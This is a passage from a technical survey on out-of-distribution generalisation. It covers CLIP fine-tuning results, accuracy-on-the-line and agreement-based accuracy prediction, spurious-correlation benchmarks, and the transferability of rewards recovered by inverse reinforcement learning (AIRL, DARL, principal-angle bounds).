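Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretrained features and learn few new ones that generalise. The results only partly support this. Poorly aligned images are harder for any model, including the one trained on the test domain. Terra Incognita also has a large effect on the averages. On its poorly aligned images, CLIPood's accuracy was 19.9%, compared with 83.2% for the model trained on the test domain. Averaged over the other four datasets, the corresponding figures are 66.4% and 74.0%.

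CLIPood also gained more over OpenCLIP without fine-tuning on poorly aligned images (9.0 points) than on well-aligned ones (5.7 points). Some of that difference is expected, because OpenCLIP's own scores determined which images counted as poorly aligned, and another model will not have exactly the same weaknesses. But it suggests that the network learned something useful, through fine-tuning on the training domains, about images it had not handled well before.

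### Broad coverage as a solution

One response to these findings is that covering the test domain in pretraining is acceptable. Wortsman and colleagues see the robustness of CLIP and similar models as a sign that large, varied datasets are promising. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggested collecting some cartoons, and web-scale pretraining in effect does this for many styles at once.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues' own results give this view some support. Replacing 16 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by about one point. They also found that a model trained on many natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Pretraining data may therefore not need many examples of every domain, as long as it contains some of each.

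A model's accuracy on paintings may come from paintings in its pretraining data. This doesn't matter to a developer whose users will upload paintings, but it makes a DomainBed score less reliable for predicting accuracy on data that the web hardly contains. On Camelyon17's tissue slides, for example, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) reports zero-shot CLIP accuracies of 50.5% at the training hospitals and 51.6% at an unseen one, about the same as random guessing between tumour and healthy tissue.

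Even there, pretraining may provide useful features, as the low error of Galstyan and colleagues' frozen ImageNet network on the same dataset suggests. The network could not identify tumours from pretraining alone, but its features could separate tumour from healthy tissue given labelled examples from other hospitals.

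## Predicting accuracy on unseen domains from accuracy on familiar ones

Before using a network at a new site, developers can measure its accuracy on held-out data from the training domains (in-distribution accuracy), but they usually lack the labels to measure its accuracy at the new site (out-of-distribution accuracy). Bounds like that of Ben-David and colleagues limit how far the two can differ, but the limit is loose when the domains are far apart. In practice, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that out-of-distribution accuracy often rises almost linearly with in-distribution accuracy across many models.

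### Accuracy on the line

Their experiments covered more than 3,000 models and had three steps:

1. Train many models on the same data, varying the architecture, the settings, the amount of data and the length of training.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on two test sets, one from the training distribution and one from another distribution.
3. Plot each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the vertical axis, after transforming both.

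The transformation is the probit, $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into about 2, so it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line has a slope $a$ and an offset $b$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{out}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{in}}) + b.$$

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a line with a slope of 0.842 and an offset of −0.216 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on its imitation, CIFAR-10.1. The table shows this line's predictions.

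| In-distribution accuracy | After the probit | Value on the line | Predicted out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.49 | 68.9% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.86 | 80.6% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.17 | 87.9% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.74 | 95.9% |

A slope below 1 means that the gap between the transformed accuracies widens as models improve. In percentage points, however, the gap narrows at high accuracy. An improvement from 95% to 99% on CIFAR-10 comes with a gain of eight points on CIFAR-10.1. The offset is about what the line needs to pass through the accuracy of random guessing. Guessing among ten classes gets 10% on both test sets, and the line predicts 9.8% on CIFAR-10.1 for a model that gets 10% on CIFAR-10.

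The fit is very close on several datasets. $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.995 for 1,060 models on CIFAR-10.1, 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNetV2, and 0.984 for 162 models on the satellite images of FMoW. On CIFAR-10, older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests followed the same line as neural networks. Models trained on as little as 1% of the data were less accurate on both familiar and unseen domains, but they stayed on the line.

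Miller and colleagues derive such a line for a simple case. Two classes have normally distributed inputs, centred on opposite points. In the new domain, the distance between the centres changes by a factor $\alpha$, the noise changes by a factor $\gamma$, and the centres also move in a random direction. For a linear classifier, the slope is about $\alpha/\gamma$. If the distance shrinks to 0.7 of its old value and the noise stays the same, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to about 87.5%. The random movement hardly matters when the inputs have many dimensions, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses.

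This derivation requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifiers. A reversed spurious correlation breaks that condition because it changes the feature that many of the classifiers rely on.

### Where the line breaks down

Miller and colleagues found clear exceptions. On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at the unseen one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation, and strong data augmentation only reduced it.

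Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images also weakened the relationship, to an $R^2$ of 0.44. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. This agrees with the paper's theory, in which the relationship is linear if the shift scales the covariance of the data without changing its shape.

The effect of pretraining depends on the dataset. On FMoW's satellite images, ImageNet pretraining moved models up the existing line relating accuracy on familiar domains to accuracy on unseen ones, but on iWildCam's camera-trap pictures it put them on a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new cameras, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly above. Fine-tuning settings can also move a model off the line, as Wortsman and colleagues found when they compared two learning rates.

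Choosing the model with the best validation accuracy on the training domains is a sound rule if accuracy on the new domain rises linearly with accuracy on the training domains, but it may select one of the worst models if that relationship fails. Checking whether the relationship holds seems to require labels from the new domain.

### Estimating the line without labels

Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line from unlabelled data. They measured how often two networks give the same answer, whether or not it is correct. This agreement follows a line only on datasets where accuracy does too, and the two lines usually have nearly the same slope and offset.

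The following invented example has three networks that classify animals, and a new camera whose pictures have no labels.

| Pair | Agreement on familiar cameras | Agreement on the new camera | Familiar, after the probit | New, after the probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90.0% | 79.5% | 1.28 | 0.82 |
| A and C | 85.0% | 73.5% | 1.04 | 0.63 |
| B and C | 80.0% | 68.2% | 0.84 | 0.47 |

1. Fit a line to the last two columns. Its slope is 0.80 and its offset is −0.20.
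2. Measure network A's accuracy on labelled pictures from the familiar cameras. Suppose that it is 92%, which the probit turns into 1.41.
3. Put this value into the line: $0.80 \times 1.41 - 0.20 = 0.92$.
4. Reverse the transformation. The predicted accuracy on the new camera is 82%.

Baek and colleagues call this procedure ALine-S. Their more accurate version, ALine-D, also uses the agreement of each particular pair. For networks $h$ and $h'$ it assumes

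$$\tfrac12\big[z_{\text{out}}(h) + z_{\text{out}}(h')\big] = u_{\text{out}} + a\Big(\tfrac12\big[z_{\text{in}}(h) + z_{\text{in}}(h')\big] - u_{\text{in}}\Big),$$

where $z$ is a network's transformed accuracy and $u$ the pair's transformed agreement. Each pair gives one equation, and three or more networks give enough equations to solve for every unknown accuracy. If network A disagrees with the others at the new site more than the line predicts, its estimated accuracy falls.

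The next table gives the average error of the accuracy predictions, in percentage points. Average threshold confidence, a competing method, counts how many of the model's predictions exceed a confidence threshold set on familiar data.

| Test set | R² of the agreement line | Error of ALine-D | Error of average threshold confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
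| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| FMoW | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| iWildCam | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

A developer could have seen from the low $R^2$ on the last two datasets that the estimates should not be trusted. But a high $R^2$ does not guarantee a good estimate. On CIFAR-10.2, another imitation of CIFAR-10, the agreement points lie almost exactly on a line, but its slope differs from that of the accuracy line. For a network with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the agreement line gives an estimate of 80.2%, while the accuracy line gives 75.7%. ALine-D is also not always the best method, since averaging the networks' confidence in their answers had a slightly lower error on iWildCam, of 4.5 points.

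Baek and colleagues used checkpoints from a single training run, instead of hundreds of separate networks, to predict accuracy with an average error of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. But the slopes and offsets match only for neural networks, and nobody has fully explained why. *ODP-Bench* (2025) provides 1,444 trained models for comparing such predictors, and notes that earlier comparisons rarely included domain generalisation datasets.

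Measuring agreement also cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share. If every network classifies the digits in Colored MNIST by colour, any two will agree on nearly every image in both the training domains and the reversed domain. The method would then predict an accuracy of about 85% in the reversed domain, where the true accuracy is 10%.

### Whether the benchmarks test for spurious correlations

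A model that exploited spurious correlations should gain accuracy on familiar data and lose it elsewhere, so the linear relationship between the two accuracies suggests that such correlations do little harm in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the relationship instead reflects a flaw in the benchmarks, because most of the standard test sets do not contain the shifts that would make spurious features harmful.

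Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a network that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many X-rays of this condition show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube can do well at any hospital whose X-rays mostly show treated patients, but it will miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis. Testing it at a second hospital where most X-rays also show treated patients would not expose the problem.

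A valid test therefore needs a particular kind of shift. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) shows that a benchmark is reliable when the spurious correlation reverses in the test domain or becomes weak enough relative to the noise. In a small example of what "weak enough" can mean, the label is $+1$ or $-1$. One stable feature equals the label plus noise with variance 1, and one spurious feature equals the label times a mean $m$, plus noise with the same variance. In training, $m$ is 1, so the best classifier adds the two features.

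| Mean m in the test domain | Accuracy using both features | Accuracy using the stable feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no shift) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| 0.2 | 80.2% | 84.1% |
| −0.5 | 63.8% | 84.1% |

When $m$ falls to 0.5, the spurious feature is only half as strong, but the classifier that uses it is still more accurate. A benchmark with this shift would favour classifiers that rely on the spurious feature. The order changes only when $m$ drops below 0.41, so the correlation must weaken more than moderately, though it does not have to reverse.

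Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line, the correlation between accuracy on familiar domains and accuracy on unseen ones, disappears when their conditions hold. They then check the leading datasets and find that most still show the correlation, so these datasets do not meet the conditions. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports strong positive correlations for the sketches in PACS (0.81) and location L46 in Terra Incognita (0.89), among other test sets.

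Few datasets meet the condition. Colored MNIST does when the test domain is the one with reversed colours, but the training domains matter too. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), adding a training domain that also had reversed colours brought accuracy on the worst domain much closer to the median. For realistic tests, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions. A pandemic, for example, changes which patients get an X-ray and why, so it could break links between a hospital's routines and its diagnoses.

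However, the absence of a line does not prove that a benchmark is valid. On CIFAR-10, noise disrupted the linear relationship even though no correlation was reversed. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can even make the relationship negative. Camelyon17 has no precise line, but Miller and colleagues' results do not establish whether the cause is a hospital's staining, similarity between patches from the same slide, or something else.

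Whether a benchmark is misspecified also depends on its purpose. If the same feature helps at nearly every camera site, a developer who wants the highest average accuracy at new sites has good reason to use it. A benchmark where accuracy on familiar sites predicts accuracy on unseen ones measures what that developer needs, but it is a poor test of whether a method ignores features that could fail.

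### Searching a test set for hidden failures

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue that even test sets on which accuracy rises linearly with accuracy on familiar data contain many images on which the models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse. Averaging over all the images hides this, as in this invented example with three models and 100 test images.

| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Correct on 70 daytime images | Correct on 30 infrared images | Accuracy on all 100 |
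|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 42 | 15 | 57% |
| B | 85% | 49 | 12 | 61% |
| C | 90% | 56 | 9 | 65% |

Their method, OODSelect, looks for such images without knowing which are infrared:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the training domains and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record whether each model classifies each test image correctly.
3. Choose a subset size $S$ and give every test image $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

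$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{in}},\, \mathrm{acc}_{\text{out}}^{\,s}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2,$$

where the correlation is across models, after the probit, and $\mathrm{acc}_{\text{out}}^{\,s}$ is accuracy on the weighted images. The second term keeps the total weight close to $S$.

4. Measure the correlation on the chosen subset again, with models that played no part in choosing it.

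The table lists the largest subset on which the correlation was about −0.3 or lower. CivilComments is a set of online comments that a model has to label as toxic or not.

| Test set | Examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from an unseen source | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
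| VLCS, LabelMe | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, L46 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 on the subset. On Terra Incognita, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 pictures. That subset includes partly hidden animals and infrared shots, while the remaining pictures include animals in the centre of the frame by day.

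Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues count any correlation above 0.3 as accuracy on the line, a much looser standard than the near-perfect fits of Miller and colleagues. Even Camelyon17 could meet this standard, since Baek and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 0.263 for it, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

### Is such a search bound to succeed?

The negative correlations carried over to models not used in the search, which suggests they were not just luck. A search through tens of thousands of images might find some that happen to favour the weaker models used in the search, but this effect should not carry over to other models. The correlations were weaker but still negative when the models for the search and the final check came from different families, such as ResNets and vision transformers. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and on PACS the search found only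 a small subset with a negative correlation.

However, the search and the final check used the same images. The results show that these X-rays behave this way for many models, but not that 77% of next year's X-rays would. To show that, researchers would need a description of the group that identifies its members among new images.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues have made limited progress on this. In the X-ray subset, 68% of patients have a condition recorded as "Pleural Other", compared with 61% in the full test set, a modest difference for such large samples. When the researchers used language models to describe the subsets of ordinary photographs, the results were inconsistent.

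The size of a subset can also mislead, because a correlation depends on the direction of a trend and not on how steep it is. In the example with 100 images, suppose that model B correctly classifies every daytime image that A does, and C every one that B does. Only 14 daytime images then separate the models. Removing these leaves 86 images, of which A gets 57 right, B 54 and C 51. The correlation is strongly negative on this 86% of the test set, but only the 30 infrared images cause it, because the three models are either all right or all wrong on each of the other 56.

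Wrong labels are another possible cause. In a task with two classes, a better model is more likely to recognise the true class of a mislabelled image, and its correct answer then counts as an error. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue that difficulty and label noise cannot explain their results, because the images with the most errors have a correlation near zero. This check is weaker than it seems, because if almost every model gets an image wrong, the models barely differ and there is little to correlate.

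They also tested image-text models without training them on the task, and found positive correlations on the same subsets, 0.62 on VLCS and 0.84 on Terra Incognita. If wrong labels were the main cause, better image-text models should have done worse there too. The difference suggests that the cause is something the other models learned from the training domains, although the image-text models may have seen these public datasets in pretraining.

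The search therefore finds real patterns, but it does not measure how common they are or prove that spurious correlations cause them. The abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings rightly states only that the positive correlation "can be an artifact" of averaging over different kinds of examples.

### What this does to the case for plain training

DomainBed found that plain training matches specialised methods, and this still holds for average accuracy on its datasets. It is much weaker evidence that plain training is enough wherever a model might fail by relying on a spurious correlation. If using every feature that predicts the label improves accuracy on most of these datasets, a method that discards unreliable features will gain nothing on them and may lose accuracy, even if it works as intended.

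Better benchmarks would not necessarily favour the specialised methods, though. On Colored MNIST and on the intensive-care data with a strong added shortcut, these methods mostly failed, as plain training did, when researchers chose the settings using data from the training domains.

One benchmark, even a well-designed one, cannot settle which method to use. Benchmarks for spurious correlations often rank methods differently, and a method that ranks high on one can rank low on another. For example, sampling all groups at equal rates helped on Waterbirds but not on MultiNLI.

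Choosing between models is difficult for the same reason as choosing between methods. Stanford HAI reports that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues advise against selecting models by evaluations that do not resemble the intended use, and recommend caution with averages across datasets. The most direct remedy is to label some data from the new site for a final check. A random sample of 400 images would measure an accuracy near 80% to within about four percentage points either way. If 120 of them were infrared and the model got 40% of those right, the margin for that group would be about nine points, still small enough to show that the model does poorly on infrared images.

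## Rewards inferred from demonstrations when the environment changes

In the earlier parcel robot example, a reward that fitted every demonstration could favour the wrong behaviour once somebody moved the desk. The same can happen when the robot changes, for instance if it loses the use of a leg.

### Markov decision processes and inverse reinforcement learning

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, and dynamics $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the probability of each next state $s'$. It also has a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The best policy $\pi$ maximises the expected discounted total:

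$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ in total.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers from an expert's demonstrations a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. Behavioural cloning, a simpler alternative, trains a policy to copy the expert's action in each state. A cloned policy contains only actions that suited the original environment, but a developer can use an inferred reward to train a new policy for different dynamics.

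Many rewards fit the same behaviour, however. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Most of the methods in this section avoid this trivial answer by assuming that the expert acts somewhat randomly and chooses better actions more often:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp Q(s,a).$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, including a bonus for randomness. If two actions have values of 2 and 1, the expert takes the better one 73% of the time. If the reward were zero everywhere, the expert would act randomly, so purposeful demonstrations rule out that reward.

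### Potential shaping

Even this assumption leaves a large family of rewards that fit equally well. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that the best policy stays the same after the following change to the reward, for any function $\Phi$ of the state:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

$\Phi$ is the potential, and the change is called potential shaping. Along any path, the $\gamma\Phi(s')$ from one step cancels the discounted $-\Phi(s)$ from the next, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. This term depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other added term preserves the optimal policies under all dynamics.

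Shaping causes trouble when the learned reward depends only on the state and action, because the reward then has the next state under the training dynamics built into it. Suppose a robot starts in a hall with two doors, one to an office and one to a storeroom, and can't leave either room once it enters. It earns 1 for each step it spends in the office and nothing elsewhere. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the office is worth 10, the hall 9 and the storeroom 0. If the potential equals these values, the shaped rewards in the hall are as follows.

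| Action in the hall | Leads in training to | Shaped reward | Leads after the rooms swap to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Office | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | Storeroom |
| Right | Storeroom | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 | Office |
| Wait | Hall | 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 | Hall |

Inside either room, the shaped reward is 0. In the training building, going left is the best choice under both the shaped reward and the true reward. After the office and storeroom swap places, the shaped reward still favours going left, so a robot trained on it would end up in the storeroom and earn nothing. Going right would have earned a true total of 9.

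If the robot instead computed the shaping term from the room it actually enters, the reward for going right after the swap would be 0 and the reward for going left would be −9. Shaping of this kind doesn't change which policy is optimal under any dynamics.

### AIRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method, AIRL, that tries to separate the true reward from the shaping. It trains a policy together with a discriminator, a classifier that tells the expert's behaviour from the policy's:

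1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator $D$ to distinguish these records from the expert's demonstrations.
3. Reward the policy with $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which is high for behaviour that looks like the expert's.
4. Improve the policy on this reward and repeat.

The discriminator has a special form, where $f$ is a learned function:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

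If the policy takes an action 20% of the time and $\exp f$ is 0.6, then $D = 0.6/(0.6+0.2) = 0.75$. The reward for that action is $\log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10$, so the policy learns to take it more often. Training converges when the policy matches the expert and $D$ is 0.5 everywhere. Then $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's probability for each action.

Without further restrictions, this $f$ is of little use in a new environment. It measures how good each action is compared with the alternatives under the training dynamics, so it has the same fault as the shaped reward in the hall. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into a reward $g$ and a shaping term with potential $h$:

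$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s).$$

After training, they discard $h$ and keep $g$. They prove that if the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, an ideally trained $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, while $h$ equals the value of each state plus a constant. In the hall example, $h$ would account for the values 10, 9 and 0, and $g$ would be 1 higher in the office than elsewhere.

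### When a state-only reward is enough

Fu and colleagues also give a more general theorem. Suppose the true reward and the learned reward both depend only on the state and lead to the same best policy under the training dynamics. Then the learned reward leads to the right policy under all dynamics, provided that the training dynamics link all the states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some third state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

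A robot that has to move one square at every step on a chessboard breaks the linking condition, because each move takes it to a square of the other colour. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a learned reward could be 1 too low on every white square and 0.9 too high on every black one. These errors add up to the same total on every route from a given square, so no demonstration could reveal them. But a second robot that could stand still might use this reward and wait on a black square to collect the extra 0.9. The condition would have held if the first robot could also have waited, because it could then have reached both colours from any square.

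The theorem also seems to need deterministic dynamics, as a later example shows. Fu and colleagues add a converse, that a reward which works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. The converse also needs a qualification, because shaping based on the actual next state is harmless under all dynamics.

### A moved wall and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues tested transfer in three settings. In each, they trained an expert on a known reward, hid that reward from the IRL method, and used the reward the method inferred to train a new policy under changed dynamics.

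The first test used small random MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions, in which only one state gave a reward. The state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward and led to the best policy under new dynamics. A version whose reward could also depend on the action learned a shaped reward, and the resulting policy was only slightly better than acting at random.

In the second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. During training the way around the wall was on the left, but at test time it was on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led the point to the goal. The rewards that depended on actions favoured the old route, which was now blocked.

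In the third test, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled the two front legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. The following table gives average scores over five runs. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) copies the expert's behaviour without recovering a reward, and GAN-GCL is an older adversarial method that evaluates whole trajectories instead of single steps.

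| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on the state-only AIRL reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on the state-only GAN-GCL reward | −43.4 |
| Policy copied by GAIL from the healthy ant | −58.8 |

With the AIRL reward, the ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, whereas the healthy ant had run sideways. No demonstration had shown this gait, so the reward must have contained some information about the goal. Even so, the ant scored only about 41% of what it achieved with the true reward, so "robust" in the paper's title means much better than copying but far from matching the true reward.

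### Rewards that depend on actions

Many true rewards depend on actions as well as states. A delivery robot's owner may care how much electricity each movement uses, and a passenger may care how hard a car brakes. A state-only reward cannot represent these preferences directly, and leaving them out can lower performance even when the environment stays the same. In Fu and colleagues' tests without transfer, state-only AIRL scored 891.9 on a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, while the version with actions scored 1,839.8, about as much as the expert. On the healthy ant, the state-only version scored 1,089.3 and the version with actions scored 1,238.6.

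Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, call the state-only assumption too strict for many environments. Their method, DARL, lets the reward depend on actions but is meant to keep it from depending on the dynamics. Two networks turn the state and the action into features, and a penalty discourages features that help to predict the next state. In the hall example, this would make it harder for the reward to depend on the left door leading to the office.

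DARL also addresses a second weakness of adversarial methods. By the end of training, the discriminator has long been trained to distinguish the expert from a nearly expert policy, and may no longer recognise a bad one. When Luo and colleagues examined a GAIL run on Half-Cheetah, the final discriminator gave higher rewards to poor behaviour than to good behaviour. A new policy starts out poor, so such a reward would mislead it from the beginning. DARL therefore saves a copy of the discriminator every five rounds of training and averages the rewards from the saved copies.

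To test transfer, Luo and colleagues changed the strength of gravity and trained new policies on the learned rewards. After each policy update, they checked whether the learned and true rewards agreed on whether the policy had improved. The table gives the share of updates on which the two rewards agreed.

| Task | DARL | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, with actions | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
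| Half-Cheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Walker | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Random agreement would score about 0.5, so state-only AIRL was little better than chance on three tasks and worse on the fourth. Policies trained on DARL's reward performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. The comparison somewhat favours rewards that already work, because each method is scored on policies trained with its own reward, and agreement is easier when those policies improve steadily than when they change aimlessly.

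DARL has no guarantee like AIRL's theorem, and its results depend on the strength of the penalty. On Half-Cheetah, a policy learned nothing under the new gravity without the penalty, while too strong a penalty removed information that the reward depended on. An action is often good or bad because of its consequences, so hiding them will sometimes hide the goal as well.

### Learning from two environments

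Varied demonstrations can replace some of these restrictions on the reward. Suppose a second expert works in the building where the rooms have swapped places and therefore goes right. The shaped reward gives −9 for going right, so it is inconsistent with this behaviour and can be ruled out. A second environment helps in the same way as a second training hospital that does not use metal tokens.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out when two environments are enough. Assume that both experts have the same true reward and act somewhat randomly, as described above. Full knowledge of one expert's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping. The possible errors are all the functions of the form

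$$u(s,a) = f(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,f(s'),$$

where $P$ is that environment's dynamics and $f$ is any function of the state. These functions make up a set $\mathcal{U}_P$ with as many dimensions as there are states. With 20 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 100 numbers, and one expert leaves 20 dimensions of uncertainty.

A second expert rules out every error that is not also in the set for the second environment. A constant added to the reward is in both sets, but it never changes the best policy. Nothing else remains if

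$$\mathrm{rank}\big[\,E - \gamma P^0,\;\; E - \gamma P^1\,\big] = 2|\mathcal{S}| - 1,$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, $P^0$ and $P^1$ are the two environments' dynamics in matrix form, and $E$ is the matrix that copies each state's value to all its actions. Rolland and colleagues derived this rank condition in 2022. Two environments can therefore be enough, even with many states, whereas invariant risk minimisation in the linear case needs more training domains than there are spurious features. The difference is that the condition assumes complete knowledge of both experts' policies and of how each expert chooses actions.

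### A flipped reward that almost fits

In practice, developers have a limited number of demonstrations and know each policy only approximately. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how bad the results can be, using an example with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, 0 and 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

In the first environment, the next state is state 0 with probability 75% whatever the agent does, so the first expert chooses its actions at random. In the second environment, the next state is state 0 with probability 25%, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount $\beta$.

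If the sign of the reward is flipped, so that state 1 gives a reward of −1, the new reward still fits the first expert perfectly, because random behaviour is still optimal. It also nearly fits the second. If $\beta$ is 0.01, the second expert takes action 0 in state 0 about 49.8% of the time, and under the flipped reward the figure would be 50.2%. Telling these apart reliably would take tens of thousands of observed choices. Yet the rank condition holds for any $\beta$ above zero, so perfect knowledge of the two policies would determine the reward.

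In a third environment, the agent in state 1 can choose freely between staying and moving to state 0, and from state 0 it always returns to state 1. An agent trained on the true reward would stay in state 1 about 66% of the time, while one trained on the flipped reward would stay about 36% of the time. Two sets of demonstrations that satisfy the textbook condition could therefore produce a reward that reverses the true preference.

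The first environment also appears to be a counterexample to Fu and colleagues' theorem for state-only rewards. The true and flipped rewards depend only on the state and lead to the same policy, and the states are linked. If the dynamics were deterministic, such rewards could differ only by a constant. But when the dynamics are random, two actions can lead to the same mixture of next states, so it may be impossible to tell from behaviour which of those states is better.

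### Principal angles

The rank condition either holds or fails. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with a measure of how much the two environments differ. They treat $\mathcal{U}_{P^0}$ and $\mathcal{U}_{P^1}$ as flat surfaces in the space of all rewards and measure the angles between them.

The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one surface and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. Two sheets of card that meet along a fold have a first angle of zero, because both contain the fold, and a second angle equal to the opening between them. The surfaces for two environments both contain the shared constants, so their first angle is always zero. The second angle is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. In the two-state example, it shrinks towards zero as $\beta$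 does.

A small angle makes the true reward hard to locate, just as two nearly parallel lines make it hard to locate the point where they cross. Each expert places the true reward within some margin of a line, so the reward lies where the two bands overlap. If the margin is 0.1 and the lines cross at 60 degrees, the estimate is at most $0.1/\sin 30° = 0.2$ from the truth. If they cross at 2 degrees, the overlap is long and thin, and the error can reach $0.1/\sin 1° = 5.7$.

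The first of their two main theorems covers two experts. Let $\hat\varepsilon$ be the most that either expert falls short of the best possible score under the learned reward, so that a small $\hat\varepsilon$ means a good fit. A policy trained on the learned reward then falls short of the best true score by at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

under any dynamics whatsoever. Here $\theta_2$ is the second principal angle, and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the problem and on how randomly the experts act. The factor $1/\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$ is 2 at 90 degrees, 15 at 30 degrees and about 3,300 at 2 degrees.

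The second theorem covers a single expert with dynamics $P^0$ and a new environment with dynamics $P$. The loss there is at most

$$\varepsilon_P = \frac{2}{\eta}\max\Big\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\; D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}(P^0,P)\Big\},$$

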